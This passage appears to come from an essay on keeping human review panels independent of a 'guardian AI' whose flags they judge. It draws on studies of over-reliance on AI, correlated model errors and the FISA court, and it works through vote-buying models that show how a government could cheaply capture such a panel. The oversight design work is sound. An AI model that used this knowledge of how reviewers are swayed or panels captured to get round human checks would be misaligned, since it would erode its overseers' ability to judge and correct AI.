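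We can't calculate L for the main review because nobody labeled the reviewed ads blind. Agarwaal and colleagues warn that the reviewers' 75% acceptance rate need not conflict with the test, in which 46% of the AI's findings were right. The AI flagged 70% of the scenes in the main review and only 47% of the test scenes, so the reviewed ads probably contained more faults, and a larger share of the findings would then have been right. If that share was 75%, the reviewers could have accepted exactly the correct findings. If it was 46%, as in the test, then even reviewers who accepted every correct finding must also have accepted 54% of the wrong ones, and L was at most about 1.9.

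Another comparison avoids this problem. On 60 of the ads, the majority marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when they could see the AI's findings. Two people who later reviewed the same ads without the findings marked an average of 26%. One of them had also taken part in the first review, two weeks earlier. That person marked 57% of the scenes with the findings and 19% without.

The AI's findings clearly changed what people marked, but some of the change was probably an improvement. A reviewer can easily miss an extra pocket on a pair of trousers, then confirm it once someone points to it. The reviewer who worked both ways also tired when working without the AI's help. The share of scenes they marked fell from 25% in the first 20 ads to 12% in the last 20, while their median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. So the lower figure isn't a reliable count of the real faults either.

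But the same reviewers rejected 153 of the AI's 187 flags for mispronounced words. They had good reason to, since only 31% of this AI's flags had been right in a blind test. The most likely explanation for the contrast is that anyone can replay a word and hear whether it sounds right, whereas comparing a moving product with a set of catalog photos takes work.

Research on explanations fits this account. According to *Trusting the Tool*, an AI's explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A long report on viral genetics would be persuasive and very hard to check, so it would put the vaccine panel at the greatest risk of over-reliance.

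### When reviewers have something else to go on

The shoppers did not simply accept the AI's summary when the customer reviews contradicted it. In those cases, 46% of attitude ratings stayed the same after people read the summary, but only 23% did after they read the reviews. Only the reviews could displace an opinion people had already formed. Wang, Goyal and colleagues had predicted that people would side with the AI. Four short product reviews are much easier to read than virus data, but the result suggests that direct access to the underlying evidence can undo some of a summary's effect.

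People can also move away from a machine's advice over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations, then drifted back to their old habits. This counts against the idea that reviewers always inherit the AI's view, though the old habits weren't necessarily better. People notice some errors too. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 82% of participants who received no warning reported noticing mistakes in the AI's advice. Those who accepted more of its biased advice still tended to find it more helpful.

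The weakest premise is that reviewers have no source besides the AI, because they can also hear from the decision-maker. A government that wants to release a vaccine, for example, will send its own virologists to explain why the flag is wrong. The reviewers may not understand the science well enough to judge each side's claims, but Goldman argues that they can still learn something from the exchange. If one side answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, that is some evidence of who knows more. He adds that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide, since a skilled debater can give them without knowing much. An AI's answers would always be quick and smooth.

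The government's evidence is also slanted. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A panel that hears only from the AI that raised the concern and the government that wants to proceed may get two selective accounts. Where the accounts contradict each other, the reviewers at least know what to investigate. But both may leave out a fact that is awkward for both parties, such as a cheap alternative that the government rejected and the AI overlooked. And if the government's virologists prepared their case with the same AI, the panel has fewer independent sources than it seems to.

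### A court that hears one side

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court shows what can happen when people review one-sided files for decades. Its judges decide whether the government may monitor suspected spies and terrorists. The hearings are secret and exclude the suspects, who would evade surveillance if they knew about it. The government selects the cases, describes the evidence and drafts the order it wants the judge to sign.

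The court approves more than 99% of the applications it receives each year, according to Lawfare. A rate that high limits how informative the judges' approval can be, though it doesn't prove that they approve everything put before them. For approval to be as informative as the vote of the panel with L = 9, no more than about one application in 90 could be unjustified. That is possible if government lawyers weed out nearly all the bad applications themselves. But about ten in eleven of the guardian AI's flags are wrong, so if its panel upheld 99% of them, L could not exceed about 1.01.

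The court argues in its defense that most of its influence comes before an application is final. Vote Smart's *FISA Court* reproduces an October 2013 letter to Congress from Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge. Over three months that year, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted. The government altered many other applications before filing, or never filed them, often after hearing that a judge would not approve. The yearly statistics at the time counted only final applications, so they did not reflect any of this.

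Walton (2013) conceded that it can be a judgment call whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone caused it. The legal scholar Stephen Vladeck told CIO Australia that the figure was "practically useless" without knowing what kind of resistance the court had offered, and he doubted it was very forceful. Walton's letter also disclosed that the court's legal staff might meet government lawyers two or three times a week. KBIA (2013) observed that this could look like close cooperation with the people under review.

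In newer figures, the number of changes the court made depends heavily on the method of counting. The federal courts' administrative office reported that the court received 257 proposed applications in 2025. The court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied 3 entirely, so it changed or refused nearly four in ten. The Department of Justice, which counts changes to final applications for electronic surveillance, reported only 8 modifications.

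Even the higher count doesn't show that the judges can detect a misleading file. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had earlier given another US agency information about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. A different judge approved each application, and the three later judges added little protection because they were reading similar files. A judge can question a weak argument or narrow an overly broad order, but she has no reason to ask about a fact that nothing in the file suggests.

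Congress had already provided for outside advocates in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, mainly for cases that raise new or important legal questions. The act also requires yearly statistics on the court's decisions, including the advocates' appointments, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The law was in force when the government first applied to monitor Page in 2016, so the possibility of appointing an advocate did not prevent the omissions. An advocate who gets only the government's file can argue that its evidence is too weak, but will find it as hard as the judge does to discover what the government left out.

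## Which procedures keep reviewers' judgment separate from the AI's?

People find it hard to discount an AI's view once they have read it, so a panel that wants independent judgments has to collect them beforehand. Five procedures could help, in the order that a flagged decision would meet them:

| Procedure | Source of dependence it removes | What it leaves in place | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
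| Neutral case file without the flag | The AI's wording and the authority of its warning | The AI's choice of facts, if the file relies on them | A skilled writer, and some delay |
| Private judgment, recorded first | The pull of the AI's conclusion | Mistakes that people and the AI make separately | Two rounds of work, and less benefit from a correct AI |
| Evidence from the panel's own staff | The AI's control of the evidence | Flaws in all the available data | Money, weeks of work and more people who know the secret |
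| Advocate for the decision | One-sided argument | Facts that neither side has | Another insider, and a tilt toward approval |
| Simultaneous vote before discussion | Reviewers copying one another | Everything they all read | A vote that makes no use of colleagues' knowledge |

### A case file without the flag

A clerk who works for the panel, rather than the AI, could write the first thing that reviewers read. She would describe the vaccine order and ask whether it should go ahead, without mentioning that an AI objects. She would include the facts from both slanted briefs described earlier, so reviewers would know how many people will die if the country waits and that the government could start with one island.

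Reviewers can't always tell whether an opinion came from an AI or a person, at least in medicine. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists received diagnostic material on newborns' brain scans from either an AI or a junior colleague, and had to say which had produced it. They were unsure in 48% of the 1,519 cases. When they guessed, they were right 52% of the time, which is close to chance. The source of a long argument about viral genetics would probably be harder to hide.

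Hiding the flag itself is more difficult. If the panel meets only when the AI has flagged something, reviewers can infer the flag from receiving a file. The clerk who prepares the file may also be biased or fail to see what matters. If the danger lies in one mutation on page 400, reviewers could easily miss it until the AI points it out. So reviewers should read a neutral file before the AI's report, but still read the report.

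### Judging before reading the AI's report

Each reviewer would read the file alone and write down her verdict, her estimate of the risk and her reasons before opening the AI's report. She could then change her mind, but her original answers would stay on record. If seven of nine reviewers wanted to allow the release before they read the report and all nine wanted to block it afterward, everyone would know that the unanimous verdict came largely from the AI.

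In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI systems that write and test software, Ghanem (2026) recommends such records. He argues that a reviewer who reads a machine's verdict before forming her own view can lose her independence from it.

People seem to be influenced less by an AI's prediction when they form their own impression first. In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed an experiment in which groups of 11 people judged, one after another, whether a news story was true. The AI's prediction influenced people as much as the judgments of about six earlier participants when they saw it before forming an impression, but only as much as those of between three and four when they saw it afterward.

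Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer weakens the AI's influence but doesn't remove it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists' final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to their own independent estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. Their estimates moved toward the AI's whether this made them better or worse. A panel therefore needs to keep reviewers' initial votes, because their final votes mix their own judgment with the AI's.

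Delaying the AI's opinion can make reviewers less accurate when the AI is good. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial, doctors scored 75% on diagnostic cases with conventional resources, 82% with an AI as a second opinion and 85% with it as a first opinion. The gap between 82% and 85% could easily be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who started with the AI did 8.9% better, which was statistically significant. The AI alone scored 87%, so it was usually a good guide. The trial gives weaker support for starting with a guardian AI's report, because about ten in eleven of the guardian's flags are wrong.

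Reviewing AI flags after an independent judgment can be quick. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that senior readers in the British screening study examined 1,345 AI flags on women whom other readers had already cleared. They handled about 90% of the flags at least as fast as a routine scan. They called back 55 women and found 11 cancers, a rate of 20%, close to the center's usual 22%. In a simulation, a stricter AI setting cut the flags by a third and still caught 10 of the 11 cancers. These figures don't show how many of the dismissed flags were correct.

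### The hybrid confirmation tree

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of separate judgment with AI advice. It studies the hybrid confirmation tree, a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person breaks the tie, also without the AI's advice.

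The study used 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The tree was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice on all 10 datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The gain came from the cases where the first person and the AI disagreed:

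| Who settled the disagreement | Sided with a correct AI | Rejected a wrong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tiebreaker | 71% | 47% |
| The same person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |

The 80% mostly reflects stubbornness rather than good judgment. People who disagreed with the AI usually kept their answer, even when the AI was right (66% of the time). When the AI was wrong, they had already found the correct answer and only had to keep it. A tiebreaker had to find it from scratch, on cases the AI had gotten wrong and that were often hard for people too, and did so slightly less than half the time.

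In 100 typical cases, the AI was right in about 21 disagreements and wrong in about 13. The tree therefore gained about 8 correct answers (21 × 0.37) and lost about 4 (13 × 0.33). This net gain depended on the AI being right often, as it was in 77% of all cases. Counting agreements as well, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong, so the two methods would be equally accurate if the AI were right about 53% of the time.

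In the running example, about 9% of the guardian AI's flags are correct. If the same differences held for 10 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, the tree would stop about one more catastrophe than advised reviewers would and block about 12 more sound decisions. The tree would be worth using only if a missed catastrophe were more than about 11 times as bad as a mistaken block. In the vaccine case, where a mistaken block leads to 40,000 deaths, the new disease would have to kill more than about 450,000 people to justify using the tree.

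Part of the problem is that the AI has a vote in the tree. Its flag always counts as a vote to block, so either person can stop the decision by agreeing. If each person would uphold 70% of flags on catastrophic decisions and 30% of flags on sound ones, and they err independently, the tree upholds 91% of the flags on catastrophic decisions (1 − 0.3²) and 51% of those on sound ones (1 − 0.7²). Nine such reviewers voting by majority, without the AI, would uphold 90% and 10%. A panel should therefore copy the tree's use of separate judgments but leave out the AI's vote.

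Berger and colleagues simulated the pairings by combining the recorded answers of people who had worked alone, so nobody in the study actually broke a tie. A real tiebreaker would know that the case was disputed and might take more care. Warren and colleagues report that the radiologists who arbitrated between Google's AI and human readers in London overruled 74% of the AI's false alarms, although 93% of the cases they reviewed involved healthy women. But they worked in pairs, could see the AI's marks and often had earlier scans that the AI didn't analyze, so we can't credit the difference to extra care.

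For separate judgment to help, reviewers must also be able to do the task. A reviewer who knows nothing about viruses can judge the vaccine independently, but would be guessing. When the AI explained its advice, the tree was clearly better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in 3. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, which unaided people judged correctly 51% of the time. A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), shows that the tree is most likely to beat both the AI alone and a vote of three people when human and AI accuracy are similar and their errors are not strongly correlated. The tree also used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than a vote of three.

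### Evidence and arguments that the AI didn't choose

Reviewers who read a neutral file and judge it privately still depend on the AI if it supplied all the facts. The panel's own staff could reduce this dependence by ordering laboratory tests, demanding the government's records and questioning scientists whom the AI did not cite. The senior readers in the British screening study had a source other than the AI, the women's earlier scans, and dismissed more than half of the extra flags after looking at them.

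Giving reviewers different evidence may also help them disagree in useful ways. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes research in which AI agents with different evidence avoided herding and revised their views more substantially than agents that all had the same evidence. People may not behave the same way, but the finding suggests that staff could give each reviewer a different laboratory's results before they judge the case privately, then share all the results with everyone.

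The obvious drawback is delay, since growing a virus through many generations could take weeks while infections double every week. A permanent staff could start earlier, for instance when a government first orders research on a self-spreading vaccine, but it would then investigate many projects that never lead to a flag. Every extra scientist and clerk could also leak information.

Ghanem points out that two organizations can have different managers, budgets and technical teams and still share blind spots because they use the same AI model. If the panel's staff search the literature with the guardian AI, they are likely to miss the same papers it missed. Ghanem recommends checking AI work with conventional software where possible. For example, a standard program for comparing gene sequences wouldn't rely on the AI's assumptions about how viruses mutate, though it could answer only narrow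 questions.

An advocate for the decision would look for the best case for releasing the vaccine and for faults in the AI's report. The government will argue for its own order, but it may argue badly or hold back awkward facts, which an advocate working for the panel has less reason to do. Like the outside advocates at the US surveillance court, the panel's advocate can't discover what is missing from the file without some power to investigate, so the advocate and the panel's staff need each other.

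An advocate can also do harm if reviewers have read only a neutral file. The nine reviewers from the comparison with the tree block 90% of the catastrophic decisions and 10% of the sound ones. If they had read a neutral file and an advocate moved them toward approval as much as the slanted AI summaries moved people's attitudes in the search experiment, the majority would block only 75% of the catastrophic decisions and 3% of the sound ones. If they had instead read an equally slanted warning from the AI, the same advocate would cancel its effect. The advocate should therefore appear only after reviewers have read the AI's report.

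### Voting at the same time

Reviewers who vote in sequence can copy earlier votes. Lu and colleagues model this as an *information cascade*, in which people give up their own impressions because the visible evidence outweighs them. In their version, everyone also sees the same AI prediction. Each person adds up the evidence for each side, counting a source that is right with probability p as log(p/(1 − p)).

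Suppose that nine reviewers vote in turn on which of two equally likely answers is right, and each sees the AI's prediction and the earlier votes. A reviewer's own impression is right 70% of the time, and the AI is right 85% of the time. The first reviewer follows the AI even if she privately disagrees, because it is more accurate than she is. The second reviewer therefore learns nothing new from her vote and follows the AI for the same reason, as do all the others. An outsider who mistook the nine votes for independent judgments would put the odds that they were right at about 2,000 to 1. The true odds are less than 6 to 1, because the votes reflect only the AI's prediction.

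If reviewers vote in sequence and trust the AI less than themselves, the first one votes on her own impression. If her vote matches the AI's prediction, the two together outweigh the second reviewer's impression, and everyone from then on agrees with the AI. In this model, reviewers who are right 70% of the time correct a wrong AI in 62% of cases when they vote in sequence. Nine of them voting simultaneously would correct it in 90% of cases, because each would follow her own impression.

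Only private judgments recorded before reviewers read the AI's report can show what they would have thought without it. Sealed ballots hide reviewers' votes from one another, but reviewers who trust the AI more than themselves will still follow it.

Real people fell between these extremes. In the news experiment, the AI was right 75% of the time and people's own impressions only about 52%, so in the model everyone should have followed the AI. People who saw the AI's judgment after forming an impression gave it, on average, only half the weight of that impression. But about 20% gave it at least equal weight, which would be about two members of a nine-person panel.

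When reviewers vote before discussion, they can't yet learn from one another. If one virologist has noticed the decisive mutation, eight colleagues may outvote her before she can explain it. The panel can avoid this by keeping the sealed vote only as a record and holding a binding vote after the discussion.

### Reviewers' own AI assistants

All these precautions could fail if each reviewer goes home and asks an AI assistant about the virus. An assistant built on the guardian AI would reintroduce the guardian AI's mistakes. Having each reviewer use a different company's model may seem safer.

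Lu and colleagues simulated groups of 60 people, 40% of whom trusted AI too much, to compare sharing one AI with giving each person a separate one. When everyone saw the same AI, which was right 85% of the time, the group corrected 19% of the AI's mistakes. When each person had a separate AI of the same quality, the group reached the right answer in 99% of the cases where the shared AI would have misled it. But the researchers assumed that the separate AIs' mistakes were unrelated.

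In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested that assumption on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The errors of three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of this correlation comes from how Spiro defined error, as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). Two models that answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors because they faced the same outcomes. The 0.77 therefore can't go into the formula for effective panel size, which needs the correlation between panel members in whether their votes are right or wrong.

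Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but no more than we would expect if people were just getting closer to the truth. This is weak evidence that reviewers would not pick up an AI's errors. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled. It also measured their forecasts only about three months after ChatGPT's release, and compared them with answers from models that did not yet exist.

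People and models may make the same mistakes even when neither sees the other's answers, and no rule about who reads what first can remove this kind of overlap. Spiro, who could compare only five topics, found that human forecasters working before ChatGPT tended to be biased on the same topics as the models, perhaps because the models learned from human writing. *TimeSeek* (2026) found correlations of 0.19 to 0.41 between the sizes of ten models' forecasting errors and those of prediction markets, where people bet on events.

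Newer models still share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI models judge which of two answers was better and counted each judgment as right or wrong, so the study's correlations do fit the formula. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their error correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Across all six leading models in the study, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models, so choosing different companies barely helped.

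Mixing strong and weak models helped by this measure. The correlation between a leading model and a small, freely available one was only 0.07, and adding five small models to the six leading ones doubled the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three best models alone. As with human reviewers, independent errors are of limited use if the judges are often wrong.

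Pairwise correlations can also understate how often every model fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on 17 of 330 math problems. That is 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. The count is small, but on such problems a reviewer gains nothing by consulting another model.

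When voters make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

Some pairs of models are much less alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' answers deviated on 62 tasks and found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts on 113 questions, while Grok 4 differed more and so was the hardest to replace in the best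 team. They measured how similar the forecasts were, which includes agreement on correct answers. Designers would need to measure the errors of the models their reviewers use, on questions like the ones the panel will face.

Banning AI assistants altogether could make reviewers' judgments less accurate. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cites an experiment in which AI help made people's forecasts more accurate even when the researchers had instructed the AI to be overconfident. A reasonable compromise is to forbid assistants until reviewers have recorded their private judgments, then allow them and log which model each reviewer used. The log would show whether reviewers who changed their minds had all consulted the same model.

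### How to test whether judgments are separate

A panel can follow every procedure and still depend on the AI. Testers can check for this by planting cases with known answers among the real ones. They might write a sound order with a false flag, give some reviewers the AI's report along with the order, withhold the report from others until they have judged, and compare how often each group catches the AI's mistake.

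Such a test needs more cases than it may seem. Suppose that reviewers who read the report first catch 50% of the mistakes and reviewers who judge first catch 80%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases in each group must be at least

(1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2))² / (0.8 − 0.5)² ≈ 38.4,

so 39, or 78 in total. To tell 70% from 80%, each group would need nearly 300.

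Real flags can't provide these numbers. In the running example, the AI correctly flags about 10 catastrophic decisions in every 10,000, so collecting 78 correct flags would take about 78,000 major decisions. Wrong flags are ten times as common, but when the panel upholds one and blocks a sound decision, nobody learns that the decision was sound.

Counting each reviewer's vote as a separate case would reduce the number of cases needed by less than it seems to. Hossain and colleagues compared AI systems on samples of 100 cases, each judged by ten AI judges. When they treated every vote as independent, up to 28% of the samples showed a significant difference that disappeared when they counted by case. If nine reviewers have an error correlation of 0.3, their votes on each case are worth about 2.6 independent votes. A test of individual reviewers would then need about 15 cases in each group,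 rather than the 5 you would get by dividing 39 by nine.

Planted cases are also limited to mistakes that a tester thought of. Ghanem proposes a ratio to address this. Applied to a panel, it would divide the rate at which reviewers miss the AI's own mistakes by the rate at which they miss similar mistakes planted by someone else. A ratio of 1 means that the AI's mistakes are no harder for reviewers to see than the planted ones. If they miss 60% of the AI's mistakes and 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and they probably share the AI's blind spots. Ghanem has not yet tried this method. He adds that testers should keep planted cases secret and replace them regularly, because an adversary who knew them could prepare for them. A convincing fake of a government's most dangerous decision would also take a lot of work, and reviewers who suspect a drill may behave differently.

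Mixing in an equal number of decisions that the AI did not flag also prevents reviewers from inferring a warning from the arrival of a file, and it lets testers measure how often reviewers block decisions without prompting from the AI. This doubles the workload. To avoid delaying sound decisions for a test, the panel would also have to review the unflagged decisions without pausing them, or use old ones. Unflagged files are a poor way to find catastrophes that the AI missed, because with the error rates assumed earlier only about one in 99,000 would contain one. Mixing also can't hide the warning in an emergency like the vaccine order, because nine people summoned overnight will know that the AI flagged the decision.

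Testers could check for framing effects by giving half of the reviewers the brief that warns and the other half the brief that reassures, with the same evidence available to both. If the verdicts differ, the wording has influenced them. Each reviewer can read only one brief, because she would recognize the case the second time. If the two briefs shifted people's leanings by a quarter of a standard deviation in opposite directions, about 78% of one group and 61% of the other would uphold a correct flag, and testers would need well over 100 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. A panel of nine is far too small, so testers would have to recruit people with similar training and try the briefs on them before any real case arises.

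## How can a powerful decision-maker capture the panel?

Reviewers who judge independently of the AI can still deliver the verdict the government wants. A government set on releasing its vaccine could bribe reviewers, threaten them, or use their careers as leverage. It could also control what information they get, which cases reach them, or how much force their verdict has after they vote. These last three methods work even if all nine reviewers are honest.

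### Nine votes for nine pennies

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) showed that nine people can be far cheaper to bribe than one. Its example is a property developer who wants a green space that three neighbors own together, but the method also works on the vaccine panel.

Suppose that the release needs five of the nine votes and that all nine reviewers want to block it. Dal Bó measures an objection by the sum of money that would just make up for it. Say that each reviewer would need $100,000 to make up for seeing the release go ahead. The government promises each of them a penny for a vote to allow it, plus $100,000 if that vote turns out to be *pivotal*, meaning that it changed the outcome. A reviewer who gets this offer faces three possibilities:

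| Other reviewers who vote to allow | If she votes to block | If she votes to allow | Her net gain from voting to allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Blocked | Blocked | A penny |
| 4 | Blocked | Released | A penny, since the $100,000 makes up for the release |
| 5 to 8 | Released | Released | A penny |

Each reviewer does better by voting to allow the release, whatever her colleagues do. All nine therefore vote to allow it, no single vote changes the outcome, and the government owes nine pennies in total. It would have had to pay a lone reviewer with the same objection $100,000. Promising one another to vote to block wouldn't help the reviewers, because each would still gain by breaking the promise.

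The government can capture the panel by making the offer to only six of the nine reviewers. If the other three vote to block, the release passes 6 to 3, and it would still pass if any one of the six changed her mind. To an outsider, this looks like honest disagreement. In Dal Bó's model, any result from 6 to 3 up to 9 to 0 is consistent with capture, so an outsider can't detect capture from the tally alone.

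The buyer must be able to pay, or nobody will believe the offer. Here the most it could owe is about $500,000, if exactly five reviewers voted to allow the release and all five votes were pivotal. That is little money for a government. A minister could also let reviewers know that those who help will be favored for vacant posts, and that anyone who casts the deciding vote will never have to worry about her career. Threats work in a similar way. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, point out that if a buyer threatens to punish dissenters and everyone gives in, there is nobody to punish. An investigator may therefore find no dismissals after a successful threat.

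All this is theory, and nobody has caught a government using exactly this contract. Dal Bó suggests that the mechanism may help explain why some American interest groups seem to gain favors worth thousands of times what they spend on politics, but he acknowledges other explanations. He also notes that the analysis changes if people find it shameful to accept any offer. A government would have to approach at least six reviewers, and any of them could go to the police.

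### What raises the price

The most important condition in Dal Bó's result is that members care only about the outcome and the money, and not about how they themselves voted. Suppose that voting to allow the release would also trouble a reviewer's conscience or damage her reputation, and that it would take $30,000 to make up for this. A penny is no longer enough, even when her vote changes nothing. Six votes now cost $180,000. (Dal Bó's formula for larger committees has the buyer pay all nine, but six are enough.)

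If h is the harm a reviewer suffers from the release and c is the cost to her of casting the vote, the price of the panel is the smaller of

6c and 5(h + c).

The second price is for buying exactly five votes, all of them pivotal. A lone reviewer would cost h + c, or $130,000 here. The panel therefore costs more to buy than one person only if c is more than a fifth of h. Nine people who each feel that their own vote hardly matters are easier to buy than one person who knows that she alone will make the decision.

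Other changes also raise the price. The figures below leave out the cost of casting the vote except where the table mentions it:

| Conditions | Cheapest way to capture nine reviewers |
|---|---|
| Five votes allow the release; offers can depend on whether a vote is pivotal | A few pennies |
| The same, but voting to allow costs each reviewer $30,000 in conscience or reputation | $180,000 |
| Offers can depend only on each reviewer's own vote, or only on the outcome | $500,000 |
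| Seven votes allow the release, and two reviewers refuse every offer | $700,000 |
| The release needs all nine votes | $900,000 |

Unanimity is so expensive to buy because any one reviewer can then block the release. But this also lets a rival manufacturer stop a sound decision by bribing one reviewer. A later section discusses how many votes a block should take. Two incorruptible members and a threshold of seven give nearly the same protection against capture.

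Dal Bó also considers letting members vote in secret, before the main vote, on whether to require unanimity. This prevents the government from capturing the panel for almost nothing. The government has to compensate all nine reviewers if any one of them can trigger the unanimity requirement, but if triggering it takes all nine votes, the government only has to pay one reviewer $100,000 to refuse.

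Members could also sign a binding contract under which anyone who votes for the buyer's proposal pays the others. This can raise the price of buying their votes as high as they like, but it seems a poor idea for a review panel because it would fine a reviewer who honestly concluded that the vaccine was safe.

### When the buyer doesn't know how much reviewers object

Louis-Sidois and Musolff drop two of Dal Bó's assumptions. Their buyer can pay only for a member's own vote and doesn't know how strongly each member objects. In their main example, the strength of each member's objection is a number between 0 and 1 that only that member knows, with all values equally likely. The buyer announces its offers openly and wants to be certain of winning.

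If the government made offers to exactly five reviewers, each would know that the release depended on her, and it would have to pay all five the maximum of 1. It does better by offering all nine a smaller bribe b. A reviewer with objection v accepts if b > v × π, where π is the probability that her vote is pivotal. The more colleagues who have offers, the lower π is, and the less she has to be paid. With n reviewers, m of whom must vote to allow the release, the total price is

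m × C(n, m) × (m/n)^m × (1 − m/n)^(n−m).

For n = 9 and m = 5, this is about 1.3. Bribing a lone reviewer would cost 1, so the other eight add very little protection against bribery.

| Votes needed to allow the release | Price if all nine vote at once | Price if they vote in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

Requiring a larger majority clearly helps, but adding members may not. With 13 reviewers and the threshold still at five votes, the price falls to 1.1 because each vote is less likely to matter. Tripling both the original nine reviewers and the threshold, to 27 reviewers and 15 votes, raises the price only to 2.3.

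Having reviewers vote in turn can make a panel cheaper or more expensive to bribe, depending on its size. An early draft of *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019) listed sequential voting among the things that make capture cheaper. The published version finds that this holds only for large committees, where early voters take the money and rely on later ones to refuse. By its formulas, sequential voting is cheaper to buy under simple majority rule when a committee has 23 or more members. On a panel of nine, it raises the price by nearly 40%, but reviewers who can see earlier votes may copy them, which would make the panel less independent.

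The 2019 draft also recommends recruiting diverse members and requiring a large majority. "Diverse" here means that the government is unsure how strongly each member objects, not that members have varied expertise. The advice assumes that identical members all follow the same strategy. If all nine reviewers object with a strength of 0.5, the average on the varied panel, and follow the same strategy, the government can buy them for about 1.15, compared with 1.3 for the varied panel. But if they can agree on which four will give in and which five will hold out, it has to pay five of them 0.5 each, or 2.5 in total. The published paper has a three-member example with the same reversal, so this result alone doesn't justify choosing reviewers for their differences.

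Secret offers make the panel more expensive to buy. If each reviewer knows only about her own offer, she can't trust a claim that the government has also bought her colleagues, so the price rises from 1.3 to 5. The draft illustrates this with the union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who escaped conviction in a 1962 trial and later went to prison for jury tampering. According to a former associate, Hoffa approached as many jurors as he could, offered them little and barely hid it. One juror considered a promise to support his promotion enough. The case fits the model only loosely, because a single stubborn juror can prevent a conviction. Still, it suggests that reviewers should report offers to an investigator rather than to the whole panel, because news that several colleagues have been approached could persuade a wavering reviewer that her own vote no longer matters.

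### Secret ballots or published votes

A buyer who can't see how reviewers voted can't pay them for their individual votes. The buyer can still pay for the outcome, but then a pivotal vote triggers both the bribe and the release, so the buyer can no longer capture the panel for pennies. However, secret voting also makes it impossible to blame a reviewer for a bad vote.

Dal Bó compares secret and open votes, assuming that after a bad decision the public replaces the whole committee if votes are secret, but only the members who voted for it if votes are open. With the figures used above, buying the panel would cost $650,000 under a secret ballot and $180,000 with published votes. On these assumptions, published votes are cheaper to buy unless personal disgrace weighs more than five times as heavily on a reviewer as the release itself, in which case the two cost the same.

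Publishing votes, on the other hand, lets the public remove corrupt members and keep honest ones over time. Dal Bó thinks this justifies open votes in legislatures, because representatives answer to voters, and secret ballots in general elections, because voters answer to nobody. But he favors secrecy if the public can't recognize a bad vote and would reward members for it.

The vaccine panel's votes are better kept secret, at least at first. The public couldn't see the classified laboratory results, and people whose relatives were dying would probably turn on the reviewers who voted to block, so publishing the votes would add to the government's pressure on them. Publishing the votes years later, once the facts are known, would restore some accountability. It would also let a patient government check how reviewers voted and reward them then, though a minister who expects to be out of office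 by that time can't promise much.

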